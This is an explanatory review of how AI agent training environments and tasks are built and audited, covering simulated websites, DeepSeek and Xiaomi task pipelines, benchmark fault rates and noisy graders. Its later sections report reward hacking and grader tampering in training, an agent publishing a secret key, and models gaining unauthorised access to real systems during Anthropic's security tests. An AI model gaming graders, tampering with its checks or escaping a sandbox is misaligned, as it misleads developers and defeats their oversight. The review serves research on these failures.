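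The benefit of VeriEnv is harder to isolate. Training with it raised a small Llama model's score on live sites from 11.4% to 24.6%, but training the model to imitate a large collection of existing demonstrations raised the score to 24.1%. The demonstrations may have had an advantage because they included data related to the test. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained on synthetic sites also improved on three outside benchmarks. They improved most on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which are also simulations and are structured more like the training tasks.

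The studies show that small models can learn general browsing skills from simulated copies and use those skills on real consumer sites. None tests an agent on a real company's customer database or accounting system after practice on a copy, and none trains a frontier model. Scale AI, which sells simulated workplaces, says models trained in its environments improved on public benchmarks, but its announcement gives no figures.

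### How well agents use computers now

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks in ordinary desktop programs and 31 self-hosted copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim in an old-fashioned portal. It follows instructions in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask.

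When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

The 20.6% counts only tasks in which the agent got everything right. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and with partial credit the same agent scored 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks but scored 49.5% with partial credit. An employer would care more about the stricter figure, since a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Partial credit is more useful for training on tasks this hard.

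Scores also depend on how the agent acts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks when limited to one action per step rather than several. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could type commands and run scripts as well as use the screen, unlike most of the official entries on the same benchmark, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The choice of grader can matter as much. On WebHarbor's test tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% according to the scripted graders and 95.4% according to a model judge. Even by the lower figure, a frontier model would already solve most tasks of this kind, so a large collection of website copies may teach it little. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are hard enough, but each attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72. At that price, a group of 16 attempts would cost over $1,100. A developer pays less to run its own model, but with tasks this long, a few hundred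 attempts could still cost as much as a simple website copy.

### What copies get wrong or leave out

Faulty copies are common in industry as well as in research. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that there were good reasons to use copies, but that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website". To "vibe code" is to have a model write software without checking it closely. If the save button in the customer database sometimes fails, the agent gets a score of zero when it fails, even if it took the right steps. If a missing function leaves only one way to complete a task, the agent learns that way and may struggle when the real application offers several.

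Some parts of websites are hard to copy. WebHarbor replaces interactive maps and live price tickers with simpler versions. VeriEnv's coding agent struggled with sites that serve video or large numbers of documents, though a placeholder file is often enough if the task doesn't depend on the file's contents.

Invented data also tend to be too tidy. Awadallah and colleagues kept names, dates and amounts consistent, as did *OSWorld 2.0*, because otherwise a task may have no correct answer. In a real customer database, Harlow Dental might have three entries, one under a former name and one with a note saying not to use it. A developer can add such problems on purpose, and Scale AI says its environments include incomplete data and conflicting records. But someone has to think of each problem and decide on the right response.

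Most copies also lack other people. A real account manager might reply that the old address was for billing and should stay. *OSWorld 2.0* has a simulated user who answers questions and messages that arrive during a task, but only 10 of its 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only 6 require the agent to consult the user. Agents often missed the new messages or guessed instead of asking. Awadallah and colleagues use a second model as the user in training, which lets the agent practise asking for permission before it books or buys something. Simulated colleagues are probably more patient and better informed than most real ones.

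Graders based on final records can miss harm elsewhere. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab and published a secret access key with it. A grader that checks only whether the upload succeeded would reward the agent.

### Objections from the owners

Copying a site may infringe its owner's rights. *WebHarbor* took some of its images from the original sites, and acknowledges that designs, trademarks and images may belong to others. It says the copies are intended for research, not as commercial replicas. The VeriEnv paper also raises concerns about intellectual property and terms of service, and recommends copying only sites whose owners have agreed. A company that sells copies to AI developers can't rely on a research purpose in the same way.

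Software owners can also make copying harder. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google has reduced how fast outsiders can collect data from products such as Gmail.

The open disputes concern agents on live sites. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel point out that an agent lets customers avoid the advertisements Amazon sells, and expect Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access as far as competition law allows. Even a perfect copy of a shopping site is worth less to a developer if the real site blocks the developer's agent.

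### Real software and real records

The simplest alternative to a simulated copy is to run the real program. A developer can install LibreOffice or GitLab on its own machines and reset them at will, as WebArena and *OSWorld 2.0* do. Kourabi and Patel describe HUD, a company whose tools package existing software so that many agents can practise on it in parallel. Running the real program avoids most of the mistakes made in copying it. However, the developer still needs data and tasks, and this approach doesn't work for services that run only on the owner's servers.

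For some workplace software, an AI developer can work with the owner. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI with the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these companies probably help build environments or tasks, since they know their own products' quirks best, but the terms of the partnerships aren't public.

Google already owns Docs, Sheets, Gmail and Maps, so it doesn't need to imitate them. Its product managers can also see how hundreds of millions of people use them, which would help in choosing realistic tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to delay training on this data more than any technical problem will.

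Developers and their suppliers can also buy the records of real companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are already acquiring failed start-ups for their private code. In October 2026, micro1, a company that supplies AI training data, said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments, as Stanciuc reports. Such records could supply details that invented data lack, such as duplicate entries, half-finished projects and colleagues who change their minds. They also contain personal and confidential information, which the buyer would have to remove without destroying the connections that make the records useful. Because the records don't show what would have happened if employees had acted differently, the buyer still needs working software in which an agent can try other actions.

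## What developers report about the tasks behind their models

Research groups publish task sets for others to use. Developers of leading models rarely release their training tasks, but some describe them in their models' technical reports.

*DeepSeek-R1* was an early paper to report how many maths, coding, science and logic problems were used in training, and it gives enough detail to estimate how often they were repeated. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 different questions in each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The reasoning tasks on DeepSeek's list add up to only 88,000, so R1-Zero may have trained on questions that the list leaves out. Even if it used only those 88,000, it would have trained on each about four times, far fewer than the 25 repetitions that did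 no measurable harm in Tan and colleagues' maths experiments.

DeepSeek could make little use of its 66,000 general prompts because longer training on reward model scores could lead to reward hacking. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. If each step still had 32 questions, those steps used at most 12,800 of the prompts, or under a fifth. The weakness of the reward models limited this part of the training, so more prompts would not have helped.

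Later reports describe many more tasks in which a model uses tools. They include DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which preceded *MiMo-V2.6*, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Meituan. The table also includes KAT-Coder-V2.5, whose coding environments were discussed earlier.

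| Model | Date | Environments | Tasks | Domains | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | – | about 154,000 | Maths, code, science, logic, general prompts | Existing questions, GitHub, some synthetic puzzles |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | 1,827 synthetic; tens of thousands for code | about 85,000 for agents | Code, web search, code interpreter, general tool use | GitHub, the web, models |
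| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January 2026 | about 120,000 for code | 320,000 for agents | Code, web search, general tool use | GitHub, Stack Exchange sites, models |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | January 2026 | – | – | Over 20 | Automated pipeline |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | 2026 | over 100,000 | – | Code in 12 languages | – |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | September 2026 | – | – | Code, office and business software, visual work | Employees' and partners' sessions, GitHub |
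| *MiMo-V2.6* | October 2026 | thousands for professional work | – | Code, professional work, visual design, cybersecurity | GitHub, employees, models, open task sets, vendors |

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meituan release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and publish much less about the tasks used to train them. Most of what outsiders know about those tasks comes from suppliers and analysts such as Kourabi and Patel. The largest collections of tasks may therefore be missing from the table.

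### How V3.2's synthesis agent works

About 30,000 of V3.2's 85,000 agent tasks involve code. DeepSeek made 24,667 of these from GitHub bug reports and fixes, by much the same method as SWE-rebench. Another 5,908 require the model to solve problems by running code. The largest group, 50,275 tasks, requires web searches. For these, one agent researches an obscure subject and writes a question and answer, and several other agents try to answer the question. DeepSeek keeps the question only if a checking agent confirms the first agent's answer and finds all the other answers wrong.

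The remaining 4,417 tasks belong to 1,827 environments that a model built from scratch. The synthesis agent starts with a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it can run commands and search the web. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the steps:

1. The agent finds or generates relevant data, such as lists of hotels and restaurants, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools, which are functions for looking things up in the database.
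3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks the solution.
4. It runs both programs and revises either one until the solution passes.
5. It makes the task harder, updates the programs and adds tools if the existing ones are no longer enough.

The solving program can use the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly. A model in training has the same tools, so it can reach the solution too.

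In one of these tasks, a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost under 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost under 120 yuan. The conditions are looser if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a suitable itinerary means searching through many combinations, but a program can check a finished one almost instantly.

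Because the agent writes the solution and the grader together, every task has at least one answer that passes. But the agent can also get its solution to pass by loosening the grader, so the grader may not check everything the prompt requires. Finally, DeepSeek had V3.2 practise on the tasks and kept only those it solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks but not tasks whose graders accept wrong answers, because those look solvable.

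### Testing whether synthetic tasks generalise

DeepSeek checked the difficulty of the general tasks by giving 50 of them to several models. V3.2-Exp, the earlier model that had generated them, solved 12% on a single attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. Given four attempts, V3.2-Exp solved 26%. If it had a 12% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved about 40% in four. Its pass rate was therefore probably fairly high on some tasks and close to zero on many others.

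To test generalisation, DeepSeek trained a version of V3.2 from before reinforcement learning on only the synthetic general tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports substantial gains on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not used in training. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training used only code and search environments, showed no such improvement.

This fits the experiments on transfer, in which models needed practice in a new kind of environment but not necessarily a large number of tasks. However, V3.2-Exp is a different model with its own training history. Training the same starting model on code and search tasks for the same number of steps would have given a cleaner comparison.

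Xiaomi also got a different result. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that after training on about 120,000 code tasks, the company's model improved on other kinds of agent task and in maths and general reasoning. The two companies used different starting models and code tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### How V4.1-Flash's agents build and inspect tasks

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trained its models to build tasks as well as solve them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system (the grader). A good task is hard enough to be worth attempting, and its three parts have no serious flaws. DeepSeek rewards the model that builds tasks for their difficulty and correctness. It also rechecks old tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because new rollouts may expose unnoticed faults.

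Coding tasks go through several agents:

- A planning agent decides whether a project can run and be tested automatically. It then picks a starting point in the project's history, designs several substantial changes and lists what the tests should check.
- A building agent installs the project, writes the tests and the task description, tries everything out and removes any traces of the solution.
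- Several different agents attempt the task.
- An independent inspector reviews the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, broken software, tests that don't match the description, and opportunities to cheat.
- If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts any checks that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for verification.

The attempts can reveal faults that a before-and-after check misses. In the leap-year task, a test that accepts only the original repair's wording of an error message would pass that check. If three agents then correct the date function but all fail that test, the inspector has good reason to suspect it. Xiaomi uses a similar process for *MiMo-V2.6*, in which a coding agent attempts each task four times and an auditing agent looks for solutions whose scores seem wrong.

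DeepSeek doesn't report how many tasks the inspector rejects or how often its verdicts are right, but it says its models are still far from perfect at building tasks.

### Tasks built from employees' failures

DeepSeek encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and to volunteer their sessions and feedback. These sessions show which tools people use, from common business applications to specialised internal systems. DeepSeek then builds simulated versions of these tools that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output.

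DeepSeek also collects cases in which the model failed and tries to recreate the circumstances, including the available tools, the user's behaviour and whatever went wrong. Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim, the confirmation arrives late, and the agent files the claim again. DeepSeek could simulate the portal with the same delay and let the model practise until it checks for an existing claim before filing another. For coding, DeepSeek keeps sessions that were very complex or that the model handled badly, removes near-duplicates, and can start a new task from a particular point in a session.

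This source of tasks renews itself because, as the model masters the old tasks, people give it harder ones and send in new failures. EnvHarness also aims tasks at a model's weaknesses, but it only modifies existing environments, while an employee may bring in a kind of work that no one at the developer had thought of.

A single failure is weak evidence of how hard a task is, though. A model fails an impossible task every time and a task with a 50% pass rate only half the time, so a collection of failures will include too many impossible tasks. DeepSeek still has to run repeated attempts to find the tasks its model can learn from. The variety of tasks also depends heavily on the partners, because employees of an AI company write a lot of code but presumably few contracts or medical notes.

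Xiaomi also collects employees' requests, including ordinary ones for new features, debugging and maintenance, and has agents write tests for them. *MiMo-V2.6* describes other sources too, including a method in which agents pick out a function in existing source code, describe what it does and turn that description into a task. This method doesn't require a bug report or a pull request. For cybersecurity, Xiaomi uses OSS-Fuzz, which has records of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs in open-source software. The model has to write an input that triggers a particular bug, and the grader checks that the program crashes with the right type of error in the right function. Few domains have so many problems that are this easy to grade.

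### Why the counts are hard to compare

Developers count different things as environments. DeepSeek gives V3.2's total as over 1,800, but this includes only the synthetic general environments, which average 2.4 tasks each. The same report describes tens of thousands of other environments for code. Xiaomi reports about 120,000 environments for MiMo-V2-Flash's code training and the same number of code tasks, so it evidently counts each task as a separate environment.

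Zhang and colleagues count an environment as new only if its rules are new, which would give much smaller numbers. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the coding agent has the same three tools in every project, for running commands, editing text and ending the attempt. Most of the 120,000 environments could therefore count as tasks within a few environments. The 150,000 search tasks also share one set of tools and arguably one environment.

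Hardware figures can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek says that training V4.1-Flash raised the number of sandboxes it needed to run at once into the millions. But each sandbox is one running copy of an environment, so a group of 16 attempts at the leap-year task would use 16 sandboxes.

Task counts are easier to compare, but developers count tasks at different stages of filtering. V3.2's 4,417 general tasks remained after DeepSeek removed every task the model failed in all 100 attempts. Xiaomi's figures include about 30,000 problems adapted from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, some of which it later removed because they were too simple or their grading was unreliable. The V3.2 total covers only tasks for agents, although the model also trained on maths, programming and logic problems.

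A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee good results either. Search was the largest category of tasks for MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi first trained specialist models in different domains, then had a single model learn from all of them. On BrowseComp, which tests long web searches, the best specialist had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Reporting how many tasks still produced both successes and failures late in training, as Lu and colleagues did for ProRL, would be more informative.

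### Whether task counts rise with compute

The published figures are too sparse to show a trend. DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing tasks for R1 and about three times as many for V3.2. Post-training V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining it. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. It describes how it built the tasks but doesn't give a total number. For the larger model, rollouts made up 43.8% of the reinforcement learning cost, weight updates 43.5% and grading 12.7%. These figures exclude the cost of building the tasks, so they don't show how Xiaomi divided its spending between tasks and compute.

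The number of tasks in each training step shows more clearly how the need for tasks has grown. R1-Zero used 32 questions per step, while *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568, or 49 times as many, both with 16 rollouts per task. At 1,568 tasks per step, V3.2's 4,417 general tasks would last less than three steps without repetition, and all 320,000 of MiMo-V2-Flash's agent tasks would last about 204. Larger steps can mean fewer steps, but 212 steps of MiMo-V2.6 include as many rollouts as R1-Zero's entire run.

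Developers can also use more compute on each task. MiMo-V2.6's rollouts average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while R1-Zero's were capped at 65,536. Compute can therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, but only if the tasks are long enough to require it, which short maths problems are not.

### Separating the effect of tasks from other changes

Xiaomi says its key insight in training MiMo-V2-Flash on code was that adding tasks keeps improving the model. Its evidence is a curve of benchmark scores against the number of environments. But each new task also brought new rollouts and updates, so compute rose with the number of tasks. Xiaomi could have tested the claim by training a second model for just as long on fewer tasks.

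*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the observed gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked data and environments. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm. The table compares the finished model with its predecessor, in per cent.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 37.7 | 54.8 |
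| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Expert questions without images (Humanity's Last Exam) | 37.8 | 39.1 |

The scores rose most in the kinds of work for which DeepSeek built new tasks. Scores on GPQA had little room to improve, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed despite having plenty of room. This is the pattern one would expect if the new tasks caused the gains.

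However, much else changed between the two models. V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, nearly twice as many parameters in its main network and new pretraining data, and it was already better at coding before post-training. DeepSeek also trained it with more kinds of harness, and its charts show scores rising as reinforcement learning continued. DeepSeek reports no run in which only the tasks changed. It also compares better tasks with better algorithms, but testing whether tasks are the binding limit requires comparing them with compute.

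In Xiaomi's latest results, the larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score on DeepSWE rose steadily from 58.4% to 72.6% as Xiaomi used more compute, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Extra compute was still improving both models, so a shortage of tasks doesn't seem to have limited these runs. But developers choose how many tasks to prepare for a planned run, and they are more likely to publish the runs that go well. Xiaomi may have had enough tasks only because it had put a great deal of work into making them.

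## Audits of task quality: faulty graders and reward hacking

A published task count doesn't show how many of the tasks have faulty graders. A faulty task can be worse than a missing one, because the model still learns from the scores it gives.

### Two ways to grade wrongly

A grader can reject correct work (a false negative) or accept wrong work (a false positive). In the leap-year task, a test that requires one wording of an error message can cause false negatives, and a test that checks only one date can cause false positives.

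Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts repair the date function and the grader rejects one of the repairs. That repair gets an advantage of about −0.5, the same as the twelve real failures, so the update makes it less likely. The other three repairs get about +2.1, so the model still learns to repair the function, but in the style the tests accept. If the tests reject almost every correct repair, the model learns nothing, as with a task that is too hard.

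False acceptances do the most damage on hard tasks, where there are few correct attempts to outweigh them. This example uses a grader that accepts every correct attempt and 3% of wrong ones.

| In 1,000 attempts | Task with a 50% true success rate | Task with a 1% true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong attempts that the grader accepts | 15 | about 30 |
| Share of rewards that go to wrong work | 3% | 75% |

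Whether the model can still learn the hard task depends on why the grader accepts those 30 attempts. If the errors are random, a correct attempt always earns the reward and any particular mistake earns it only 3% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts under GRPO:

(1 − false negative rate − false positive rate) / σ

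Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The difference is positive whenever the grader accepts correct work more often than wrong work, so the updates favour correct work on average, even when most of the rewarded work is wrong.

But suppose all 30 accepted failures use the same trick, and the trick always passes. It then gets the same reward as a real solution, and the model starts out using it three times as often. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several correct solutions compete, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the rest. The algorithm uses only the scores, so the trick should displace real solutions in the same way.

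Different types of grader tend to make different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs that compare maths answers with a reference almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. A language model judging MATH500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

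### Audits of public task sets

Outsiders can rarely inspect private training tasks, so the best visible evidence comes from public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they found.

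At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original repair that the prompt didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the prompt. The original code change for one of these tasks fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one.

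OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, from July 2026, of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of longer coding tasks. An automatic filter read the prompts, tests and attempted solutions and flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which could be low because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

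Mathematics tasks have similar flaws, even though their answers are easier to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after further review by people, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems with expert work and removed only 12, leaving 338.

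In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 tasks from the training set of BIRD, a public dataset for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them.

| Task set | Tasks reviewed | How the reviewers chose them | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 59.4% of those reviewed |
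| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automatic filter flagged them | 27.4% or 34.1% of the full set |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 | No selection | 42% |
| BIRD training set | 600 | At random | 62% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks the audit reviewed, not all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and left 362 tasks unreviewed. Auditing tasks that a model fails also turns up mostly graders that are too strict. It would usually miss graders that accept wrong work, because they make tasks look easy.

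Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an automated attacker searched for wrong repairs that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and for at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, another set of coding environments. Making tests stricter risks rejecting correct repairs. Of the new tests that models wrote for the same study, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference repair.

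Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests that are too weak, and a model may guess or remember what the others require. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the prompt didn't specify, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

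### From benchmarks to private training tasks

The share of faulty tasks in private training sets could be higher or lower than in these benchmarks. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath. Few developers could review each of 100,000 training tasks that carefully.

On the other hand, a developer can drop training tasks that the model never solves, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. That filter misses graders that accept wrong work, so that fault may be relatively more common in private sets. DeepSeek's inspection agent looks for both kinds of fault.

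Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of the tasks a model still fails as it improves. Suppose the graders for 100 tasks in a pool of 1,000 reject every solution. Once the model has mastered 800 of the 900 sound tasks, half of the 200 it still fails are faulty. This partly explains why OpenAI found so many faults among the tasks that o3 struggled with. A developer looking for hard tasks to extend a training run will likewise find a high concentration of faulty ones.

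### Training on wrong rewards

Several groups have deliberately given models wrong rewards to see how much error training can tolerate. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, adding random grading errors at different rates. As their formula predicts, the model's accuracy rose when the grader accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it accepted wrong programs more often.

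In theory, random errors of this kind slow learning without lowering the accuracy the model finally reaches, but in a run of fixed length, slower learning still produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report scores from the same study for graders that accepted correct programs only 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The model scored 20.8 with a perfect grader, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

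In another study in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. However, its very low starting score suggests that much of the gain was in formatting. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points when it trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Two other families of open models, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to memorised test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), correct rewards produced sustained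 gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement and no sign of memorisation on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to format its answers. *Mirage or Method?* adds that a model can be very good at a kind of task without having seen the test. In either case, as in the single-problem experiments, the gains came mostly from existing ability, so they don't show that a developer can teach new skills with bad graders.

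Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset behind one of the claims that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones. Its reference answers were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. In a first sample of 20, 8 were correct, because the problem had several valid answers or the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent one. With help from GPT-5 models, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

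A model trained on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 and 10.0 points lower on the AIME competitions than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi found that scores fell by an average of 1.5 points across five benchmarks when 10% of the reference answers were wrong. Several improved algorithms, including DAPO with its dynamic sampling, didn't recover the loss when half the answers were wrong. Across five models, training on the original 600 BIRD tasks gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

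These wrong answers did more harm than random errors partly because the model was already inclined to give them, and the grader rewarded it each time it did. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, so a developer watching only the training score would have thought the run was going well.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, shows how much the type of grader error matters. On simple arithmetic tasks, a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" cut the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader. When the trigger was instead a response that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

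Noise is therefore most tolerable when it is random, when the grader is right much more often than wrong, and when correct attempts are common enough to be rewarded regularly. Developers can sometimes correct for known error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the training updates for these rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and reported better results with both artificial and real errors. But Zhu and Kang found that this kind of correction didn't help when the wrong answers matched the model's own mistakes.

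Faults outside the grader can be useful in training if the grader stays reliable. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague or changing requests and tools that sometimes failed or returned misleading results. They kept the goal of each task the same and disturbed at most half of its rollouts. On retail tasks with similar disturbances, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 36.4%, compared with 31.8% when trained without disturbances. Its results on ordinary benchmarks also improved.

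### How often models exploit graders

Reward hacking starts with a false acceptance that the model can find and repeat. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models exploited scripted graders in tool-use tasks at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3%. These rates are for finished models. During training, a successful trick can spread until the model does almost nothing else.

In one run, a language model grader accepted responses that only sounded like the start of an argument. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers that the grader accepted.

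Researchers gave eight models access to the program that ran their tests, and only two learned to tamper with it through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also had six models first imitate a set of solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

According to the survey, models that can alter their own grader learn to do so most readily when they rarely earn rewards by solving the task legitimately. A developer that runs out of tasks of suitable difficulty and moves to much harder ones may therefore get more reward hacking as well as less learning.

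### Checks and repairs

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. One of them described confirming that a task is possible by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer. Finding a grader that accepts wrong work, however, requires looking at wrong attempts.

Gupta and Joshi describe several ways to find and repair faulty graders. In one study of Python problems, checking 16 attempts per task was enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the false acceptances. One system repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. In tool-use tasks, stronger graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the rate of real successes.

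Developers can also recover correct answers that a grader has rejected. In one method, a small model rechecks only the answers that the rule-based grader rejects. This improved maths results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower, though the study doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

Graders that are language models are harder to secure. Researchers retrained one to reject the meaningless phrases that had fooled it, and the average number of false acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained graders 9–31% of the time.

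Formal proofs allow a stricter check. Epoch AI checks proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, using a program called Comparator that was designed to withstand attempts to cheat. The check still depends on stating the problem correctly. AI systems translated 18 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's set of open questions into Lean, and Epoch AI warns that the translations may still contain errors.

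### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, the company was producing private training environments faster than it could vet them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt its systems and review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the benchmark audits, because it counts environments instead of tasks and comes after earlier rounds of filtering. It may also be too low, since Anthropic found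 that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings.

Anthropic again paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It used the time to build a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or a newer version of the program. OpenAI also kept a significant number of workloads involving its Astra and cybersecurity models paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

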